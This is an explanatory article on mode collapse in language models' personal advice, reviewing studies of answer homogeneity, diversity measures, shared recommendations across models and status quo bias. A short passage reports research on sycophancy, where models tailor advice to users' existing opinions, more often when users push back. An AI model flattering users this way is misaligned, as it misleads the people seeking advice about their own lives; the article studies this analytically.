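# Mode collapse in personal advice and the loss of rare but valid options

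## What is mode collapse, and what makes a rare recommendation valid?

Mode collapse occurs when a language model's answers concentrate on one or a few possibilities even though other good answers exist. In personal advice, it can leave some people without the option that would suit them best. Suppose people write to a chatbot, "My job is wearing me out. What should I do?" Most of them would probably do well to ask their manager for a lighter load. Some should look for another job, and a few should resign before finding one. A chatbot that always recommends talking to the manager advises most of them well, but never mentions resigning to the few who should.

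Many people bring such questions to chatbots. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May 2026, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Some of them only want entertainment, but 53% of the group agreed that they go to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about one in seven online adults. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of sampled conversations with the company's Claude models, and more than half of those conversations concerned health or work.

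### How a model comes to have a usual answer

A language model generates its reply to the question about the tiring job one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, until the answer ends. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, represents all the possible results as a tree. Each fork is a choice of token, each path from root to leaf is a complete answer, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over answers, and a user sees one answer sampled from it.

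The mode is the most probable answer in that distribution. For advice, it makes sense to count recommendations rather than wordings, since thousands of differently worded replies may all give the same advice, such as "talk to your manager".

Developers shape the distribution in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to give high probability to a very large body of existing text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. After the complaint about the job, it might produce a forum reply, a second complaint or the opening of a short story. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same procedure to examples of the answers an assistant should give. Both stages are likelihood training, because they raise the probability of text that someone has supplied.

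Preference tuning comes next and uses judgments of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a program that predicts those judgments, and then adjust the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the judgments directly. Both methods penalize moving away from the starting model, and a larger weight β on this KL penalty keeps the tuned model closer to it.

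Post-training is meant to narrow a model's answers somewhat. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that developers want desirable answers to be reliable and undesirable ones rare. But the same training can also make legitimate alternatives less likely.

### What counts as mode collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of model, and Rios-Sialer observes that researchers on language models have used it loosely. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models for varied output, applies it to a model that keeps producing a few dominant responses although many alternatives would earn comparable rewards. This definition requires comparably good alternatives, so it doesn't cover a model that always names Paris as the capital of France, whose answers are concentrated but correct. Concentration can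 also be acceptable in matters of opinion. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on how models should handle human disagreement, point out that it may be entirely appropriate where people strongly agree.

The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* explains that mode collapse persists because preference tuning often makes the default answer much better, while the loss of diversity shows only across a large collection of answers. A single user can hardly notice it. For example, someone who should resign sees only one sensible paragraph about talking to a manager.

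Model collapse is a different problem from mode collapse, despite the similar name. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term for decay over generations of models, in which one model's output enters the training data of the next. Rare items vanish first because a limited sample can miss them. Suppose 10% of a model's answers recommend resigning, and its successor learns from 20 of those answers. The chance that none of the 20 recommends resigning is 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and a successor that has missed the option cannot pass it on to later models. Real data slows the decay. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists accumulating real data as one of the remedies.

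Mode collapse doesn't require such a chain of models and can appear in the first one. But the two terms sometimes overlap in the literature. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies at least eight definitions of model collapse, and one of them, the loss or blurring of modes present in real data, is sometimes called mode collapse.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Anthropic's classifier found it in 9% of the conversations that sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. A sycophantic model adapts its advice to the user's opinion. It would tell a tired employee who longs to quit to leave and one who is afraid to quit to stay, whereas a collapsed model would give both the same advice. Sycophantic advice can therefore look varied, but the variety follows what users already think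 and may have little to do with what suits them.

Some uniform answers are deliberate. Anthropic reports that in high-stakes conversations, such as those about medication doses or infant care, Claude acknowledges its limits and recommends human help. Dierking and colleagues accept narrow defaults like this when context is missing, provided that the assistant drops the default once it has the context. In their example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products, but it should switch when it learns that the user is vegan. This condition matters in Anthropic's own data, because some users told Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so a referral alone would not help them.

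### Four failures that can occur separately

Researchers measure several different things under the heading of mode collapse or close to it.

- *Repetition.* One model returns much the same answer every time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, call this intra-model repetition.
- *Agreement between models.* Models from different developers converge on the same answer, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. A second opinion from another chatbot is then worth little. This is one form of homogenization, a word that also covers growing likeness in the work and choices of the people who use the models.
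- *Unresponsiveness.* The answer does not change with the person's situation. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied models that default to one reassuring manner, whether the person is in crisis, in denial or in need of practical instructions.
- *Loss of steerability.* The model cannot take up a given perspective even when the user asks for it outright.

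Dierking and colleagues distinguish loss of steerability from what they call default collapse, in which a model concentrates on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model may recommend talking to the manager to everyone who says only that their job is tiring, yet discuss resignation sensibly when a user asks for advice that puts health before income.

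The other failures can also occur separately. A program that picked one of the three recommendations at random would not keep giving the same answer, but it would be completely unresponsive to the person's situation. Two models could each repeat themselves and still disagree with each other, if one always recommended the talk and the other always recommended a job search. A study that samples one prompt fifty times therefore measures repetition, but it doesn't show whether the model would give different advice to someone in a different situation.

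### What makes a rare option valid

A rare but valid option is a recommendation that advisers or models seldom give, but that a well-informed adviser who knew the person asking would endorse. The same recommendation can therefore be valid for one person and not for another.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. It also allows further limits, such as safety. This comes close to defining a valid recommendation, but it doesn't account for the person asking, as advice must. One procedure the paper proposes for finding reasonable answers is to poll people and drop any answer that falls below a minimum level of support. A poll on whether tired employees should resign with no new job might well drop resignation,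 even though the same respondents might approve of it for a woman with a year's savings whose doctor has told her to stop working.

Unusual advice can be harmful, and being rare doesn't make it valid. No informed adviser would tell an indebted parent to resign tomorrow and live on a credit card. Anthropic lists approval of quitting "tomorrow without a plan" among its examples of sycophancy. The recommendation that is valid for the woman with savings is reckless for the parent, so whether a recommendation is valid or harmful depends on who would follow it.

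Other advice is merely novel. "Take up falconry" would raise any count of distinct answers to the question about the job, but nothing about the person makes it a good suggestion. Kumar and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem when they trained models to imitate human replies to personal problems posted on Reddit. The models' range of approaches rose to the human level, but people with experience of giving advice ranked each trained model above the original model in only about a quarter of their rankings. Much of the new material either offered comfort that let people avoid their problem or challenged them in a cynical way.

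Common advice that is wrong for the particular person is probably the most frequent of the hard cases, and it has been the hardest to see. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile written by people with professional experience in the field. Without a profile, the answers scored 5, or "safe". For the most vulnerable profiles, which combined troubles such as debt, illness and isolation, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The researchers did not check the rating model against human ratings on a large scale, so the two-point drop is a rough figure, but scores fell for all three models in both fields.

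The definition's weakness is that its adviser is imaginary. Two well-informed advisers may disagree about the woman with savings, and studies have to use stand-ins such as paid raters or a second model. The adviser may also know things that no chatbot could have known. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries of the Global South, handles this fairly by judging each reply against what the model could plausibly have learned about the user up to that point.

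### Variety, fit and a hundred people

Variety, which most papers call diversity, is how much answers to the same question differ in substance. Fit is how well a recommendation suits the person who asked. The two can diverge widely, as a small invented example shows.

A hundred people send the chatbot the same sentence about their tiring job. Option A, asking the manager for a lighter load, suits 60 of them. Option B, looking for another job while staying in this one, suits 30. Option C, resigning now, suits 10. Each person has exactly one suitable option, and the chatbot cannot tell which from the sentence.

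| What the chatbot does | Served among the 60 | Served among the 30 | Served among the 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Draws A, B or C at random in the proportions 60/30/10 | 36 | 9 | 1 | 46 |
| Lists all three | up to 60 | up to 30 | up to 10 | up to 100 |
| Learns enough about each person first | up to 60 | up to 30 | up to 10 | up to 100 |

The random draw serves fewer people than always recommending A because it ignores what each person needs. On average, 60% of the 60 people who need A get it, as do 30% of the 30 who need B and 10% of the 10 who need C, so the draw serves 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 people instead of 60. No other lottery would do better than always recommending A. If the chatbot recommends A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, it serves 60a + 30b + 10c people on average, so each percentage point moved from A to B lowers that average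 by 0.3 people, and each point moved from A to C lowers it by 0.5.

The same arithmetic appears in psychology experiments on choice. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* describes a task with two buttons, one that wins on 70% of trials and one that wins on 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who presses it on 70% of trials and the other button on the rest wins 58%.

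A chatbot can recommend each option in the right proportion and still give it to the wrong people. Suppose it recommends A to exactly 60 people, B to 30 and C to 10. If each recommendation goes to the right person, all 100 people get what they need. In the worst arrangement, the 40 people who need B or C all receive A, which leaves only 20 As for the 60 who need them, so only 20 people get what they need. A measure of variety would give both arrangements the same score.

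Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar case with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer a certain option. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still reproduces the overall 50–50 split. Matching a population's proportions is a sensible aim for a model that simulates a survey, a use Sorensen and colleagues discuss under the name "distributional pluralism", but it is the wrong aim for a model that advises one person at a time.

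When a chatbot offers a list instead of a single suggestion, the person can choose from it. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) worked out how this changes the problem for systems that recommend items such as films, in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*. Suppose the chatbot makes three suggestions. If it scores each one separately, it will pick three versions of A, because they contain 1.8 suitable suggestions on average (3 × 0.6), while A, B and C contain only one. But a person can follow just one piece of advice, so the list only needs to include one suggestion that suits them. Three versions of A do this for 60 people, while A, B and C together do it for everyone.

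In Peng and colleagues' full model, suggestions of the same type also vary in quality, which can justify including several of the common type. Under one standard assumption about that variation, a good list of ten would hold roughly six As, three Bs and one C, about the same proportions that failed when used as odds in a lottery.

All of this depends on people recognizing which option suits them. If each person picks out their own option with the same probability q, the list serves 100q people, and it beats always recommending A only when q is above 0.6. Someone worn out by work may be less able to judge. A list with a condition for each option ("if you could live on savings for six months") should help more than a bare one. Sorensen and colleagues favor covering all reasonable answers in many advice settings, but they also see a danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support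 each answer has.

Information about the person helps the most. If the chatbot asked one question that revealed only whether A suits the user, and recommended B to everyone else, it would serve 90 people, the 60 who need A and the 30 who need B. A second question that separates B from C would bring the total to 100. Real users are more complicated. When Kempermann and colleagues included up to five facts about the user in the prompt, a judge with the full profile still rated the answers less safe for vulnerable users than a judge without it. The gap remained even when professionals had ranked the facts by relevance.

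With no information about the person, the most common suitable option is the best single guess if all mistakes do equal harm. If failing one of the ten people suited to C did more than six times the harm of failing one of the sixty suited to A, C would be the better recommendation. A model's mode is whatever its training made most probable, which may not be the option that suits the most people, even if it is common in text or popular with raters. A chatbot that always recommended B would be just as repetitive as one that always recommended A, but it would suit only 30 people in a hundred.

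## How much variety do language models' answers lack?

Researchers measure variety by sampling a model repeatedly on the same prompt and calculating how much the answers differ. The same set of answers can score as varied on one measure and uniform on another.

### Four measures of variety

The most common measure is mean pairwise cosine similarity. A program called an embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with related content get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, their mean similarity is 0.77, and a higher mean indicates less variety. This measure can miss differences in the advice itself, because two replies to the complaint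 about the tiring job will share a topic, vocabulary and tone even if one recommends talking to the manager and the other recommends resigning.

A simpler approach is to count the distinct answers in k samples, but this count doesn't depend on how often each answer appears. If eight of ten replies recommend the talk, one a job search and one resignation, the count is three, the same as if the replies were split four, three and three. Someone also has to decide when two answers are different.

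Entropy takes frequency into account. If pᵢ is the share of answers that give recommendation i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Raising e to that power gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy. For shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.90 and the effective number is about 2.5. Both values would stay the same if the three options swapped shares.

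Coverage is the proportion of all valid answers that appear at least once. Africa has 54 capitals by the usual count, so a model that named only six of them in a hundred attempts would have a coverage of 11%. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) proposes evaluating models by the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning they show users. It reports that leading models often reduce large sets of valid answers to "small canonical subsets". Measuring coverage requires a list of the valid answers, which nobody has for most personal problems.

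The table shows all four measures for a hundred sampled answers about the tiring job. Recommendation A is to talk to the manager, B is to look for another job and C is to resign. Any two answers are assumed to have a similarity of 0.9 if they make the same recommendation and 0.7 if they make different ones.

| Answers sampled | Mean similarity | Distinct answers | Effective number | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
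| 100 A | 0.90 | 1 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90 A, 9 B, 1 C | 0.86 | 3 | 1.4 | 100% |
| 60 A, 30 B, 10 C | 0.79 | 3 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 10 A, 30 B, 60 C | 0.79 | 3 | 2.5 | 100% |

A chatbot that mostly recommends resigning gets the same scores on all four measures as one that recommends it to 10% of users, although random draws from the first chatbot's answers would suit only 21 of the hundred people on average, compared with 46 for the second. The measures use no information about the person who asked, so they can't measure how well the advice fits that person.

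### The Artificial Hivemind and the dispute about it

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues searched a public collection of chatbot conversations and kept 26,070 short English queries that allow more than one good answer. Creative writing was the largest category, at 58%. About 11% of the queries asked for recommendations and 4.1% for personal advice, such as whether to help a girlfriend pay for the house she was buying.

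The researchers put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per query from each. For the 25 models described in detail, the 50 answers had a mean similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

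Rewording a question changed the answers little. In a test of 42 models, the mean similarity was 0.82 among answers to one wording and 0.78 between those answers and answers to paraphrases. The answers also varied only slightly more when a question had more reasonable answers. Their mean similarity was 0.80 for queries that at least one human rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

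Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same question, from people or models, would be more similar than that. They obtained the original answers of 43 models and looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

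The objection reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. When Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. The stricter baseline may be too high because it also comes from models' answers. If models share a style that people don't, their answers will resemble each other even when the ideas differ.

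Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models' metaphors for time formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant comparison and many rare ones. When they had a language model label the comparisons in the 43 models' answers, rivers appeared in 90% of the answers, weaving in only 3%, and other comparisons even less often. Time was also a favorable example for the original argument, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

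Newer models behave much the same way. In a new sample from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers from the same model had a mean similarity of 0.805, and rivers appeared in about 80% of the metaphors for time. Some of the apparent variety came from models that offered several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of different metaphors was only 1.9.

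Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be. This is a serious gap, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) describes a design that would allow a fairer comparison. It asks GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for exactly one creative product per request, to match how its human samples were produced.

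### Counting answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to pick any word at all. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. The study compared answers without embeddings, counting two as the same only if the words matched exactly, apart from plurals and spelling variants.

"Oak" made up 95% of the trees the models named, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses, and for the median prompt, the most common answer made up 58%. When the models could choose any English word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. "Oak" led just as clearly when Parikh dropped the one-word limit, so the limit doesn't explain the lack of variety.

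In the census, Parikh also compared models with people in 20 categories, using older psychological data on the first example that came to people's minds. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories, and their most common answer had an average share of 69%, against 36% for people. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, when each model got one vote per category, and 8.9 for people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of people but only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

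The tasks differed slightly, since people listed as many examples as they could and each model gave one. The people were also American undergraduates from around 2004. Parikh expects a broader population to vary more, which would widen the gap. Small changes in wording also affected the results. "Diamond" made up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt asked for a precious stone. The exact percentages therefore depend on the prompt, but the overall concentration is hard to explain as an artifact of embeddings.

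When models don't give the most common answer, they often give the same second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were "mustard". If advice works the same way, a user who asks several chatbots to find an alternative may keep getting the same one.

Some of the unusual answers were wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4 differed most from the other models, and 32% of its answers appeared in no other model's output. In a sample of 22 of these answers, 15 were valid. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. Unlike advice, the name of a tree does not have to suit the person asking, and a common answer like "oak" harms nobody. The results are still relevant to advice because they show how strongly models favor one option even when nothing in the question favors it.

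Longer answers need a different way of counting. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names does not count as a second answer. The researchers labeled pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier agreed with human judgment on 79% of test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix.

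NoveltyBench put 1,100 prompts to 20 models, ten times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 distinct answers on average and GPT-4o gave 2.9. The NoveltyBench website lists every count exactly one higher, so GPT-4o's average is either 2.9 or 3.9, both of which are low. One prompt, "What's the best car to get in 2023?", resembles a request for advice. All five of GPT-4o's published answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, whereas the eight researchers who answered it named eight different cars. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so a wider group would probably have varied at least as much.

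Zhang and colleagues leave open whether users want such variety. They point out that one person asked repeatedly which car is best would probably keep naming the same one, although a population would name many.

*NoveltyBench* has a second score, called utility, that combines variety with quality. It assumes a user has an 80% chance of asking for another answer after each one. A repeated answer adds nothing, and a reward model rates the quality of each new one. Meta's small Llama 3.2-1B produced 6.7 distinct answers but scored only 2.8 out of 10 for utility, below GPT-4o's 3.3. Much of its extra variety was therefore of little use. Even this score measures quality for users in general, not whether an answer suits the person asking.

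These results are dated, since the leaderboard contains only models tested in March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which collects scores from many benchmarks, has no *NoveltyBench* results for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The census is more current and includes GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In it, Parikh found no general trend across generations after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers over successive releases, while several of Anthropic's generation-5 models moved away from them.

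### Comparing models with a web search

A study led by the University of Copenhagen gives a more hopeful picture of change over time. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 different wordings, split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of claims per topic with the formula used for the three recommendations above.

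Larger samples of claims turn up more rare ones, so they can look more varied merely because of their size. To correct for this, the researchers trimmed the samples to the same estimated completeness. They compared the models with up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic, a baseline they call weak.

Every model scored below the search. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective number of 2,621 claims against 3,110 for the web pages. The paper's figures put GPT-5 about 16% below the search. The University of Copenhagen's press office, in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but 18.7% is how much more varied the search was than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples from the models.

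Variety rose between late 2022 and 2025 in most of the model families, but not in Alibaba's Qwen. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 improved the most over the previous generation. Giving models web pages to draw on also increased variety, raising the average effective number from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, as Zhang and colleagues had also found within model families.

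The improvement is compatible with the growing conformity Parikh found in GPT models, because the two studies measure different things. A newer model can mention more facts about trees and still name the oak whenever it has to choose one. Similarly, a reply to the tired employee could contain a dozen different facts about burnout and still end with advice to talk to the manager. For advice, the choice of recommendation matters more than the number of facts around it. Wright and colleagues also didn't check whether the claims they counted were true, so an invented fact would raise a model's score.

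### Sameness that surface measures miss

Answers can differ in wording while their content becomes more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several versions of a model through the training that turns it into an assistant. The variety of word sequences stayed level or rose, while variety in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell. A third measure, which tests whether texts make logically different claims, fell on most language tasks, though the models' stories still made distinct claims.

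Embeddings can also overstate variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors in the role of a poet known for startling images. The estimated number of directions in which the answers' embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. But when a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the new answers were hard to classify, so this count is uncertain, but the number of ideas clearly did not triple.

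*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, looks for sameness in the structure of stories, including how they open and how their emotions rise and fall. Stories remained very similar in both respects even when models were trained with methods designed to preserve variety. The developers of those methods had judged them by word-based and embedding-based measures.

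Such measures could miss repetition in the structure of advice. Ten replies to the tired employee might use different examples and suggest different words for the conversation with the manager, but all begin with sympathy and treat staying in the job as the sensible course. Counting recommendations would reveal the repetition if whoever sorts the replies treats "ask for fewer shifts" and "ask to drop a project" as versions of the same option.

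## How alike are the recommendations that models give?

Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and counted the recommendations in their 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports the main results. For a book that would change the user's life, 73% of the answers named *Man's Search for Meaning*, the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's account of surviving Nazi concentration camps. For what to study, 90% recommended computer science. For where to put US$10,000, 98% of the answers that named an investment recommended an index fund, which buys everything on a published list of stocks or bonds instead of picking among them.

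### One book, one degree, one investment

Collier sent the questions through the companies' programming interfaces, with no memory of earlier conversations and no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every chat). The models had no information about the person asking. In an ordinary app, memory might make the advice differ between users, while a shared system prompt might make it more alike, so the exact percentages may not apply there.

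According to Neely, an independent recount of Collier's published data produced slightly different figures but the same pattern. This makes a counting error unlikely. But the recount used the same answers, so it can't show whether differently worded questions would have produced as much agreement.

A pooled figure such as 73% could mean that every model names Frankl's book about three times in four, or that about three quarters of the models name it every time. In the first case a user could find another book by asking the same chatbot again, and in the second by switching to a different one. If all 65 models contributed equally, up to 17 could have always named a different book. The figures for fields of study and investments are higher, so at most six models could have always named a different field and at most one a different investment.

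When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer, as the models in Parikh's census did with condiments. For the tired employee, that second answer might be a job search, and the models would still never suggest resigning.

Specific details about the user's situation did change the answers in Collier's experiment, and so did a random number for the model to choose with. Details can make a recommendation fit the user better, whereas a random number only adds variety.

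Study and career advice looks similar in a more controlled experiment. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models 20 questions, each worded five ways, for ranked lists of five recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers and startups. Artificial intelligence appeared in 75% of the lists, including nearly every list of fields of study, 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists. When it appeared, it usually came first, with an average rank of 1.2.

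When asked what to study, models most often recommended computer science in one experiment and AI in the other. Wording may explain the difference, because all of Trabelsi and colleagues' prompts asked for the top, best or most promising options at present, and such phrases make models recommend AI more often. Changing the question can therefore shift the most common answer to a neighboring field without making the range of answers much wider.

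Agreement looks weaker when models rank several options and the scoring depends on their order. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a web tool that asks 12 mostly inexpensive models for their "own independent opinion" on any top-three question. Each model earns full credit for an item that the other models put in the same position and half credit for one they put elsewhere in the top three. On the first few hundred questions, scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.59 for a DeepSeek model, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that named the same three items as the others but put each in a different position would score only 0.5, so these scores still reflect a good deal of overlap.

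One of the questions was what color to paint an adult's bedroom. Eleven models recommended green, cream or greige, and Gemini recommended terracotta. The tool's developer liked the terracotta but found that outlying answers were generally more likely to be interesting than to be better than the other models'.

### Advice that favors what already exists

Talking to the manager is the most common advice for the tired employee, and it also changes the least. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer existing arrangements. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy and put each to at least six of 11 models, for 54,888 prompts in all.

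The policy questions were the most tightly controlled part. In one that ScholarPeer describes, a political staffer asked about a plan to stop wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the plan. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

The researchers used 24 scenarios of this kind and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. A separate model sorted the 28,800 replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

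Because the trade-offs were evenly spread, a chatbot with fixed limits would match these averages if it approved new plans with a trade-off of up to 34% and existing plans with a trade-off of up to 70%. The real replies were less consistent, since the chatbot in the turbine example refused a new plan with a trade-off of only 1%.

The study also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 70% corresponds to odds of 2.3 and 34% to odds of 0.5, a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio probably comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same dilemma, which tends to give a larger ratio than overall averages do. The percentages are easier to interpret, and they show that approval roughly doubled.

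The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the replies, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. A user who asked another chatbot for a second opinion would probably have found the same preference.

Part of the effect could be a bias toward the word "no". PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on research in which language models favored inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no" when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". In the turbine example, a chatbot biased toward "no" would reject both the new pause and its repeal, as would one with status quo bias. Asking a chatbot "Should I leave my job?" and then "Should I stay in my job?" would distinguish the two explanations. Status quo bias would produce "no" and then "yes", while a bias toward "no"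 would produce "no" both times.

A preference for existing plans is sometimes reasonable. An existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and undoing it has its own drawbacks. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes accepts that favoring the status quo may be very good in some areas, such as proven medical advice, but argues that change is needed on climate. In personal advice, the same caution would protect someone about to resign on impulse but hold back someone with good reason to leave.

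The results for cars are closer to personal advice and harder to interpret. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a pretend user whose old car was electric, a finding the researchers call tentative. This could be status quo bias, but it could also be good advice, because someone who has owned an electric car probably has a place to charge it.

The chatbots also took account of where users lived, recommending electric cars more often to a user in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to one in Canada. But in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them, and Wynes reports the same for almost every place the study covered. A chatbot that always recommended the most common local choice would recommend an electric car to every Norwegian, which is more often than Norwegians buy them. The shortfall in Norway suggests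 that the models' usual answer doesn't come only from local buying habits.

A chatbot could match a country's car sales exactly and still give bad advice, because some buyers choose badly and some people who ask about cars should not buy one. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) notes, for example, that buying an electric car would not be a high-impact climate choice for someone without a car, because living without a car saves more carbon.

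The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recommendations for recipes and home heating. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. The bias therefore varies by subject, so the policy result may not apply to jobs or relationships.

Status quo bias is also different from mode collapse. A chatbot that told everyone to keep what they have would give different advice to the owner of an electric car and the owner of a diesel, while a collapsed chatbot would recommend the same car to both. For the tired employee, both faults produce the same advice, because the most common recommendation also keeps the person in the job. Counting answers would not show which fault was responsible.

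### Strategy advice for companies

Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona found a related pattern in business advice. Fortune (2026) reports that when they asked several language models for guidance on a workplace issue, the models tended to give the response most in line with current buzzwords instead of the one that best suited the scenario. The researchers named this tendency "trendslop" and, in *Harvard Business Review*, compared the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant".

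This experiment comes closer to measuring fit than Collier's does, because the models had a scenario to respond to. A fashionable answer that ignores the scenario is a poor fit, even if it is good advice in general. But strategists often disagree about what a company should do, so the result depends on how well the researchers could establish which response suited each scenario.

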